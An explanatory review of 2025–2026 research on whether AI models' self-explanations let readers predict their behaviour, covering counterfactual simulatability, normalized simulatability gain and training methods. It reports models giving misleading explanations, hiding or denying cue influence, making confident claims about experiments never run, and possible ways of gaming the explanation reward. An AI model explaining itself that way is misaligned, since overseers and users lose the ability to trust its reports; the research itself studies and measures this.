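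A model that classifies an input as a likely test won't necessarily act differently, but the auditor then has a reason to doubt that its good conduct will continue outside the test. Financial auditors avoid some of this problem by examining transactions from a year that is already over. A bank could similarly audit its loan model's past decisions, made before anyone chose them for examination, and mix any new test applications with real ones.

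## Measuring an AI's self-explanation by the predictions it allows

A bank can audit its loan model by resubmitting an old application with one entry changed and checking whether the decision changes. It can also score the model's explanation of the original decision by showing it to someone and asking them to predict the new decision before they see it, because a faithful explanation should make the prediction easier. Researchers use the term counterfactual simulatability for how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs on changed versions of the original input, called counterfactual inputs.

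### How the test works

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The tester changes the input, for instance by moving a loan applicant to another postcode.
3. A simulator, which can be a person or another AI model, sees the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and predicts the model's new answer.
4. The simulator predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
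5. The tester runs the model on the changed input and compares its real answer with both predictions.

The test doesn't require knowing the model's true reasons, because the last step provides the answer to check the prediction against. The simulator has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tell their AI simulators that assuming the model will be right does not work, even when the question looks simple.

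*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and Hase and Bansal (2020), and was the first paper to apply it to free-text explanations. Earlier tests of free-text explanations asked people to predict the model's answer to the original question, which the explanation often gives away. For example, the explanation "I refused her because of her postcode" already states that the model refused her.

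In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked, it answered "no". The explanation was reasonable as a statement about Morocco, but it would lead a reader to predict GPT-4's second answer incorrectly.

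Chen and colleagues measured the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of changed questions on which the reader's inference from the explanation matches the model's answer, counting only questions about which the explanation implies something. Generality is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so "humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork". On yes-or-no questions, the explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%. Precision had almost no correlation (.01) with how plausible people found the explanations. Noise in the plausibility ratings can't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated at .39. For a developer thinking of rewarding approval, this is direct evidence that people can approve of an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's answers.

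A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a reader might have guessed 70% of the answers correctly without any explanation. Step 3 provides that baseline.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues turned the two accuracies into a single score, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

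The numerator is the improvement due to the explanation, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 1 means the simulator predicts perfectly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation doesn't help, and a negative value means it makes predictions worse.

Suppose a simulator predicts the loan model's decisions on 100 changed applications and gets 70 right without an explanation.

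| Explanation | Right out of 100 | Calculation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: it weighs the whole financial picture | 70 | 0 / 30 | 0 |
| B: it refuses incomes under £20,000 | 82 | 12 / 30 | 0.40 |
| C: the income rule and the listed postcodes | 97 | 27 / 30 | 0.90 |
| Misleading: it refuses people with small savings | 64 | −6 / 30 | −0.20 |

Ranking A, B and C by score reverses the order in which readers liked them. C describes the model completely, so the three remaining errors must be the simulator's own, such as misreading a postcode. With B, the simulator makes the same three errors and another 15, and those 15 are all about well-paid applicants from listed postcodes. If the tester had chosen no such applicants, B and C would have had the same score. An NSG therefore depends on the simulator and the choice of inputs as well as on the explanation.

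Dividing by the possible improvement makes easy and hard cases comparable. An explanation that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% removes half the errors, as does one that raises it from 90% to 95%, so both score 0.50. But the score is noisy when the baseline is high. If the baseline is 95 correct predictions out of 100, one more correct prediction adds 0.20 to the NSG, compared with about 0.03 if the baseline is 70.

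### What Mayne and colleagues found

Tests with planted cues reveal an unfaithful explanation only when the model follows the cue. In an online summary of the research, Mayne, Kang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore the usual cues, and that Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Subtler cues, such as signs of a user's politics, still influence newer models, but measuring NSG doesn't require the model to follow a cue.

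The experiment, published in February 2026, tested 18 models from five families on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven collections. Six collections consisted of records about patients, employees, bank customers and people in the 1994 US census. One question described a young married woman in a low-paid, entry-level research job and asked whether she would soon leave the company. The changed input was another record from the same collection that differed in at most two features. The seventh collection contained dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill. Five AI models served as simulators.

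Every model's explanations helped on average. The table shows five of the 18, with accuracy averaged over the simulators.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B (lowest) | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B (highest) | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

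The smallest models did worst, but beyond a modest size, greater size and capability made little difference. More reasoning before the answer hardly helped either. For the Qwen models, the short explanations written for users had a higher NSG than the full chains of thought, which were about five times as long. For Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini models, stated confidence gave some indication of which explanations to trust. When Claude Opus 4.5 reported high confidence in its answer, its explanation raised the simulators' accuracy by 16.8 percentage points, compared with 8.9 points when it reported medium confidence.

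Some errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a simulator that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%. The explanations reached 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

NSG also varied widely by topic, which the averages don't show. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse, with Gemma 3 12B scoring −30.4%.

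In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Someone who believed this explanation would have predicted that it would also continue straight if the genders were swapped. When the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve, again killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but both models' answers fit a preference for sparing women better than they fit the stated principle.

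Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model (7.7% for GPT-5.2). The term is a little too strong, because it includes cases the simulators would have got wrong without the explanation. The failures mostly involved features that mattered to the task and were hard to describe. In the breast cancer questions, for example, highly misleading explanations were 1.8 times as common when the change involved radiation therapy. Changing race, sex or age in the census questions did not make them more common. There were individual exceptions, such as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained an estimate of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, then gave a different estimate when those were changed.

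The test gives no credit for honest uncertainty. GPT-5.2's explanation for its answer to another dilemma was that it chose arbitrarily. That may have been true, but a simulator can't predict an arbitrary choice. The tester could instead sample the model's answer many times and ask the simulator to forecast how often each answer appears. If the explanation was true, a proper scoring rule would then reward a simulator that used it to forecast 50%.

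### Explanations borrowed from another model

A positive NSG does not prove that an explanation describes the model. Without explanations, the simulators predicted too many changes in the model's answers. When the answer had stayed the same, they predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. An explanation that only made simulators predict the same answer more often would therefore have improved their accuracy, even if it contained nothing true about the model.

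Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the Claude models, NSG was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with borrowed ones. Across the families, borrowed explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

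In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 cited her short time at the company, and Sonnet cited her low salary and junior job for someone of her age and education. The researchers then changed her profile to show more education and a longer time at the company. GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five simulators predicted each model's new answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

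Most cases must have been less distinctive than this. Capable models probably judge a heart patient or a job on similar grounds, so a sensible explanation of one model's decisions also predicts the decisions of others. Most of an NSG of 30% may therefore reflect how well an explanation describes a typical model. The small remaining advantage is better evidence of faithfulness, though researchers dispute whether it comes from privileged access, which is a model's ability to use information about its own workings that an outside observer cannot use.

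### People as simulators

The simulators in that experiment were all AI models, and people may benefit less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no general-knowledge questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation of the answer they saw and then with it.

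| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |

The gain corresponds to an NSG of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, that is about 14 more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, though some of it may have come from seeing the same question twice. A placebo explanation like the one Lukassen and colleagues used would have separated the effect of the explanation from the effect of repetition.

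The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations didn't help more. Volunteers did well when an explanation included a criterion they could apply to the new question. But one volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this comment to illustrate explanations that persuade readers without giving them what they need to make the prediction, and that sometimes lead them to abandon a correct first guess.

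AI simulators gained far more in the same study. Explanations raised a weaker simulator's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The simulators could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On the questions that people also answered, the AI's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues had found much closer agreement between GPT-4 and people on questions from the same collection, so how well an AI can stand in for a human reader seems to depend on the details of the procedure. A developer who wants explanations that help people should check the AI simulators' scores against human ones.

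The benefit of explanations also depends on how well the simulator predicts without them. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the weakest simulator improved from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, and the strongest from 79.4% to 84.2%. The same explanations therefore had NSGs of about 34% and 23%, so scores from different simulators are not comparable.

### Fluent wording adds little

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared different kinds of explanation in one test. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Some explanations came from the models themselves. Others came from software that altered parts of the passage to find which parts most influenced the answer. The researchers either inserted those parts into a fixed template or had another model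 rewrite them as one fluent sentence.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Template naming the most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Fluent rewriting of the influential parts | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's own explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Template quoting the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's chain of thought before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |

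The template was just "The model mainly relies on the following sentences" followed by a quotation, yet it helped several times as much as the fluent version. An explanation can therefore become smoother without becoming more useful, which is a problem for any reward based on readers' ratings. This doesn't show that fluency is harmful, because the rewriting model had to be concise and may have dropped useful words.

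The figures for chains of thought probably overstate how well they describe the model. One model's chain of thought also helped GPT-5-mini predict the other models. Llama 3's added 24.0 points for Llama 3 itself and an average of 18.2 for the other two, so about three quarters of its value seems to have come from information about the passage. Some chains of thought may also have revealed the answer. In a published example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain of thought stated that the passage didn't mention this office. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, without needing any insight into how the model decides.

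### Unusual behaviour in real conversations

Self-explanations did worse when the behaviour was less orderly. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator search models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour and identify its cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. The parameter names had apparently misled it, because it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts when the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

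Simulators then predicted whether particular edits like this one would change the behaviour, given the conversation with or without the model's own explanation. For two models not specially trained to explain themselves, the explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Three tools that read a model's internal activity, including the natural language autoencoder, also did not help on similar questions.

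Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with Mayne and colleagues' results may come from the difference in tasks. An explanation can mention the few features that matter in a patient's record, which has only about a dozen, but a long conversation has hundreds, and the explanation may not mention the one that the tester changes. It was also hard to judge which edits would matter, since even those that made no difference had seemed promising enough for the investigator to try. An NSG of 30% on records with few features is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's explanations will help its users predict its behavior.

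### Choosing the changed inputs

Testers can get different results from the same explanations by choosing different inputs. Hong and Roth's volunteers gained 6 percentage points when the new question added background facts to the old one. On questions that AI models had written freely, their results ranged from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain. Mayne and colleagues describe three ways to choose inputs badly.

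One mistake is to change only one input at a time. Suppose an applicant earns £15,000 and lives in a listed postcode, and the loan model will approve her only if both her income and her postcode change. If the tester changes them one at a time, the model will refuse her both times, which would suggest that neither matters.

Altering one concept at a time can also create an incoherent input. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that does this, it produced descriptions of a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause after 40 and of a crash that killed people who were not in its path. A model's response to such inputs may reveal little about how it responds to realistic ones.

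The third is to test the simulator's knowledge of what the model believes about the world. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The tester then asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, the simulator needs to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which we couldn't expect the explanation to include. Chen and colleagues had people fill such gaps with their own knowledge, but then a model with a false belief about the weight of a dollar bill would lose points even though its explanation was faithful.

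Using real records that differ in one or two features avoids most of these problems, but it can't separate two possible reasons that always occur together. If everyone in the listed postcodes shares a phone code, for example, no real record can show whether the postcode or the phone code matters. The tester has to invent an applicant with an unusual combination of the two, which is the kind of intervention Woodward's account of causes requires. A sensible compromise is to use mostly real records and add some invented ones for these cases.

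The model can also write the changed input itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make the smallest edit to a text that would reverse their own classification of it, then ran each model on its edited text. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When a model was told to identify its reasons before editing, its explanations looked better, because the edits were smaller and closer to the passages that people had marked as important. But the explanations tended to be less faithful, because the edits reversed the answer less often. Even a successful edit is limited evidence of faithfulness, because a model that classifies film reviews can usually reverse its answer by changing "wonderful" to "terrible", whatever else influences it.

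Finally, some changes have effects no reader could foresee. Slightly rewording a prompt can change the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such unstable cases, along with edits that altered several things at once. They counted an edit as effective only if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective only if it changed it by 15 or less. Even then, they could not determine the best possible score, because some remaining effects may be unpredictable without running the model. NSG treats perfect accuracy as attainable, so in such cases even the best possible explanation would score well below 1.

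## Training models to give explanations that predict their behaviour

Developers can use a simulator's accuracy as a reward as well as a measurement. If simulators predict the loan model's decisions better from explanation C than from explanation A, training on that result should make C more common. Researchers tried several versions of this in 2026. Models readily learned to report the influence of a planted cue, but teaching them to explain behaviour whose causes nobody had chosen in advance was much harder.

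### Rewarding reasoning that helps a simulator

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, published in February 2026, Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought if it lets a simulator predict the model's answer to a changed question. In the simplest version, the change is the removal of a planted cue:

1. The researchers add a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion about the answer, and keep a copy without it.
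2. The model answers both versions, writing out its reasoning.
3. A simulator reads the version with the cue, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the other version.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to say openly that the cue influenced it. It has ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely.

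The method doesn't discourage the model from following cues, so the model can go on deferring to professors as long as it says so in its reasoning. In one example, a woman had eaten the last donut, which her husband was saving, and the prompt included the user's opinion that this wasn't morally unacceptable. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the same answer as before. A simulator could now predict that the answer would change without the user's opinion.

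Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. If cues change only 16% of answers, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 84% of the time and never catches a cue. Hase and Potts instead use

√(share of influenced answers caught × (1 − false alarm rate))

which is zero for that simulator. One that catches 60% of influenced answers with 10% false alarms scores √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 73%.

On this measure, training raised scores by about 35 points in the main experiment and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions. For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false alarm rate matters because explanations that said every cue had influenced the answer would also have raised the detection rate. Instructions worked much less well than training.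 Even with a prompt that described the test, Qwen3 235B scored 25 points below the trained version.

The rewriting step made training about five times as fast as ordinary reinforcement learning on the same reward. It also produced better results on cues absent from training (81% against 67%). Reinforcement learning alone lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, probably because longer reasoning is more likely to mention the cue by chance. With rewriting, the length hardly changed.

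The results were far weaker when another AI wrote the changed questions, for example by replacing a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases, or "most" with "least". The researchers kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator would need the reasoning. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, accuracy rose because the model's answers had become easier to predict, even for a simulator that never saw the reasoning. On the other two, the benefit of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and 3 on the other. A separate test on general exam questions showed no improvement.

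Training also helped little with cues that marked an option as incorrect. Qwen3 235B's score on these rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an option, although they changed its answer almost as often. Training on cues didn't help with the general changes, and training on the general changes didn't help with cues. The model seems to have learned to detect when something in the prompt recommends an answer and to compare that answer with its own. This worked on new cues, so the model didn't just memorize particular ones, but it is much narrower than a general ability to report what affects its answers.

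### Mentioning a factor only when it mattered

Cheah and colleagues (July 2026) reward explanations without using a simulator. They insert a word or phrase into a question and reward the explanation for mentioning it if and only if it changed the model's decision. Suppose a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model decides that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When they insert "secretly" before "stayed", the model decides that Jordan wanted to take credit. An explanation of the second decision gets a reward of 1 if it mentions the secrecy and 0 if it mentions only what colleagues do for each other.

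The algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 explanations for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If 4 of the 16 mention the secrecy, the average reward is 0.25, so training makes those 4 more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The researchers balanced the questions so that the inserted text changed the decision in half of them. A model that always or never mentions the insertion is therefore rewarded half the time. For the final score, they used the correlation across all questions between whether the insertion changed the decision and whether the model mentioned it. This correlation is zero for both strategies. When mentions are about as common as changed decisions, a correlation of 0.664 means the two match in roughly 83% of cases.

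They also tried supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Here the model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether the insertion had changed its decision. The table gives the correlations after training on each task.

| Task and inserted text | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers, random words | 0.537 | 0.552 |
| Yes-or-no answers, hints from the user | 0.664 | 0.607 |
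| Explanations, random words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Explanations, hints from the user | 0.664 | 0.607 |

All of these had started near zero. The figures for hints are identical to three decimal places under two different kinds of training, which suggests a copying error, so the exact values may be wrong.

Models given the yes-or-no training still failed to mention the influence when asked for an explanation. They could detect that a word had changed their decision and then write that the word had no effect on it. A developer therefore can't assume that teaching a model facts about its own behaviour will change what it tells users. The reward for mentioning the influence did improve the explanations, and the improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but mostly not from one kind of insertion to the other. The exception was Llama, which reached a correlation of 0.178 on hints after training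 only on random words.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model could game the reward. One was to copy long stretches of the prompt, but the share of explanation words taken from the prompt did not rise noticeably. The other was to say as little as possible to avoid mentioning something irrelevant. Explanations did become shorter, especially when the model mentioned no influence. The researchers regard this as caution, but readers would also learn less from the shorter explanations about everything other than the insertion.

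Another weakness is that a program detected mentions by matching forms of the inserted word. It would miss "covertly" as a reference to "secretly", and it would presumably count "the word *secretly* made no difference" as a mention, so a model could pass this check by naming the factor while denying its influence.

A more serious problem is that the researchers used the original model to label which insertions mattered, and didn't update those labels as training changed the model's decisions. If "secretly" no longer changes the trained model's decision, the model is still rewarded for mentioning it. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final test used the original decisions or the new ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the model's decisions shifting towards the old labels.

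### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training on outdated explanations may do less harm than expected. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models on fixed explanations of their earlier behaviour and found that the models came to explain their *current* behaviour better.

Each training example asked how the model's answer would change if a cue were removed, and the correct reply stated whether it would change and to what. The researchers took the correct replies from the original model's behaviour. They trained Qwen3 8B to minimize

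−log P(correct reply) + λ × KL(original model ‖ current model)

The first term is large when the model gives the correct reply a low probability. The second term, a regularizer, discourages the model from changing its ordinary answers while it learns to explain them. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities to the possible answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number λ sets the strength of the second term.

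The model's answers still changed somewhat during training. On multiple-choice questions with hints, its explanations matched the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time and its own current behaviour about 88% of the time. When the two behaviours required different explanations, it gave the one that matched its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about Reddit stories and 63% for decisions to refuse a request. Training had not rewarded this, because the original labels gave the other explanation in all of these cases. Guo and colleagues call the effect introspective coupling.

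To test whether the trained model's behaviour had simply become easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on correct explanations of that behaviour. The copy explained it correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% that the trained model achieved with out-of-date labels.

Without the regularizer, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the trained one. The trained model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original's on only about 54% of questions, compared with 86% when the regularizer was on. A plausible reason for the reversal is that a model can fit mostly correct labels by using the computation that produces its answers, but has to learn labels that are often wrong about its behaviour as separate facts.

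Guo and colleagues looked for such a shared computation with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from one run into another. They paired questions that had the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one question but not the other. They then copied activity from one question's run into the other's, one location at a time, and measured how far the answer and the explanation each moved towards those of the first question, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (a complete switch). Locations that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the regularizer.

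This is good evidence that answers and explanations depend on activity in the same locations, but weaker evidence that the explanations are derived from what caused the answers, because any location that carries information about the question is likely to affect both. The comparison with the unregularized model helps, but doesn't rule out this possibility.

It is unclear how accurate the labels need to be. When Guo and colleagues continually replaced the labels so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, coupling appeared if at least 70% matched, and explanations collapsed at 60% or below. Yet coupling survived when all the labels came from a Llama model whose behaviour matched Qwen's on only 53% of examples, although the accuracy of the explanations fell from 88% to 69%. The researchers suggest that random errors may do more damage than another model's consistent habits,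 but their results at some learning rates don't fit this account.

For developers, the most useful result is that explanations also changed when other training changed the model's behaviour. When researchers mixed in warm, sympathetic conversations, which tend to make models more sycophantic, the model's explanations changed along with its answers, without new labels. If this holds more widely, a developer could train explanations once and use them to learn about side effects of later training. So far the evidence covers only models trained and tested on one kind of cue, with a fixed form of reply. The method also needs a cue that sometimes changes the model's answer. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whoever is asking, it can score well by always replying that the user's role makes no difference.

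### Finding causes that nobody planted

Planted cues give researchers a known cause, but most of what users want explained has other causes. Karvonen and colleagues (August 2026) built a system called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, to find such causes in bulk. It produced the example of the misread randomNum function, and works in four stages:

1. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times.
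2. An AI investigator reads the answers and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers after each edit, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. A separate AI judge rates how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

One prompt asked Qwen3 8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its reasoning it justified the choice by noting that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. The stated reason was plausible and true of the show, but its position on the list, a cue nobody would have thought to plant, mattered much more.

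Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effect of each edit in their tests. They don't assume that the investigator's explanations are correct, though these are often convincing. This makes the data much more trustworthy, because a persuasive but mistaken investigator can't change the labels.

They used these edits in the test mentioned earlier, where three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve predictions. The tools were a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder with short descriptions of its features, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three had helped investigators in auditing games. A predictor read a conversation with Gemma 3 27B, with or without one of the tools, and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. The table gives the chance that the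 predictor assigned a higher probability to an edit that changed the behaviour than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

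Two of the tools clearly hurt Gemini. The researchers tried more tool calls, longer outputs and different instructions without finding an improvement.

The tools' outputs usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's text gave the causal link for three. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a streamer. Gemma used "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without that text, it had predicted correctly.

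Planted behaviours are easier for these tools because they leave signs that don't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word that isn't in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, where a careful reader can see it along with everything else.

The tools' defenders can reply that the tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, which an investigator then checks in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues tested this using four published successes of natural language autoencoders, including the Claude model that answered English questions in Russian. They gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts at the Russian case. This doesn't show that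 the tools are useless for the different task of searching through thousands of conversations for something odd. The main test also excludes tools that change a model's activity, because a predictor with those could come close to running the experiment itself.

### Training on natural causes

Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on the results. The model saw one of its own replies, followed by a proposed edit, and had to say whether the edit would change the behaviour. Qwen3 8B was trained on about 37,000 such examples. The investigations used to create them cost roughly $26,000, mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 carried them out. A much larger model, Qwen3.5 397B, investigated itself, so its improvement could not have come from a more capable investigator.

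Both models improved greatly on new investigations, including conversations from an automated safety-testing tool not used in training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which training had not covered. In one test, a user asked for a moral judgment and gave an opinion, and the model had to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion.

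| Model | Said "yes" when the opinion mattered | Said "yes" when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B after training | 11% | 0% |

The small model went from agreeing with everything to telling the cases apart. The large one still nearly always denied the influence, although the probability it gave to "yes" separated the cases better than before. This transfer is the best sign in these experiments that training on varied causes teaches something general. Hase and Potts trained on cues and general changes separately and found no transfer between them.

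Predicting the effect of a given edit has limited use, however, because anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what changes. Users need explanations that identify causes they hadn't thought of. The researchers therefore also trained the models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, using the investigators' reports as examples.

After training, the 397B model's explanations were right 68% of the time about whether a planted hint had caused its answer, up from 59% and slightly better than Opus 4.8 (64%). The 8B model instead learned to attribute its answers to the hint whether or not it had mattered. In the test where the hint was a user's opinion, its explanations cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not.

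Five simulators predicted how edits to the prompt would change the trained models' natural behaviour, both with and without the models' explanations. The explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. A weak simulator may benefit from any reasonable suggestion about which parts of the prompt matter, while a strong one can already work this out, so a bad suggestion can reduce its accuracy more. A developer who tested the explanations with only a weak simulator would have concluded that training had worked.

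The form of the training examples may have made this worse. Each report listed experiments with measured results, such as the effect of renaming randomNum's parameters. A model that imitates such reports learns to describe results of experiments nobody has run. Karvonen and colleagues found that the trained models' claims were often wrong but also confident and specific, which would probably make them persuasive.

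They suggest that their tests may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be right about one cause without covering the edit being tested. For behaviours with a single clear trigger, the trained models named it more often. But the same system produced both the training examples and the correct answers for that test, so some of the improvement could come from a habit shared by its investigators.

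### The dispute over privileged access

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may be using privileged access, or it may have learned from its training data what an outsider could also have learned. The standard test is to train a second model on the same data about the first, then compare how well each predicts the first model's behaviour. If both do equally well, the test gives no evidence of privileged access.

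The strongest evidence of an advantage comes from Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about Qwen3 8B, including what would happen to its answer if a hint were removed or if the researchers replaced some of its internal activity.

| Question about Qwen3 8B | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
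|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

Qwen and Llama learned from the same examples. Qwen did better on both tasks, but Llama did better when the questions were about replacing Llama's internal activity.

In a third task, models described what kind of text activates a given feature inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen scored 70.3. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 63.9, so general ability wasn't the deciding factor. Its score rose to 74.1 when Li and colleagues first trained it to convert the small model's activations into its own format. Llama 3 8B, an earlier version of the small model, scored 77.0, about the same as the small model itself. On this task, any model that represents information in a similar way has the advantage, and much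 of that advantage comes from sharing a format.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on CHIVE's data and found no advantage. They trained Qwen3 8B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples about Qwen, and then on the same number about Llama. In each case, the other model predicted the effects of edits as well as the model itself did. They offer two possible reasons for the disagreement. The advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none with hints in 2024 using other models. Or a model may have to learn its general habits from the data before any private information can improve its predictions, and this takes longer when the behaviour is varied.

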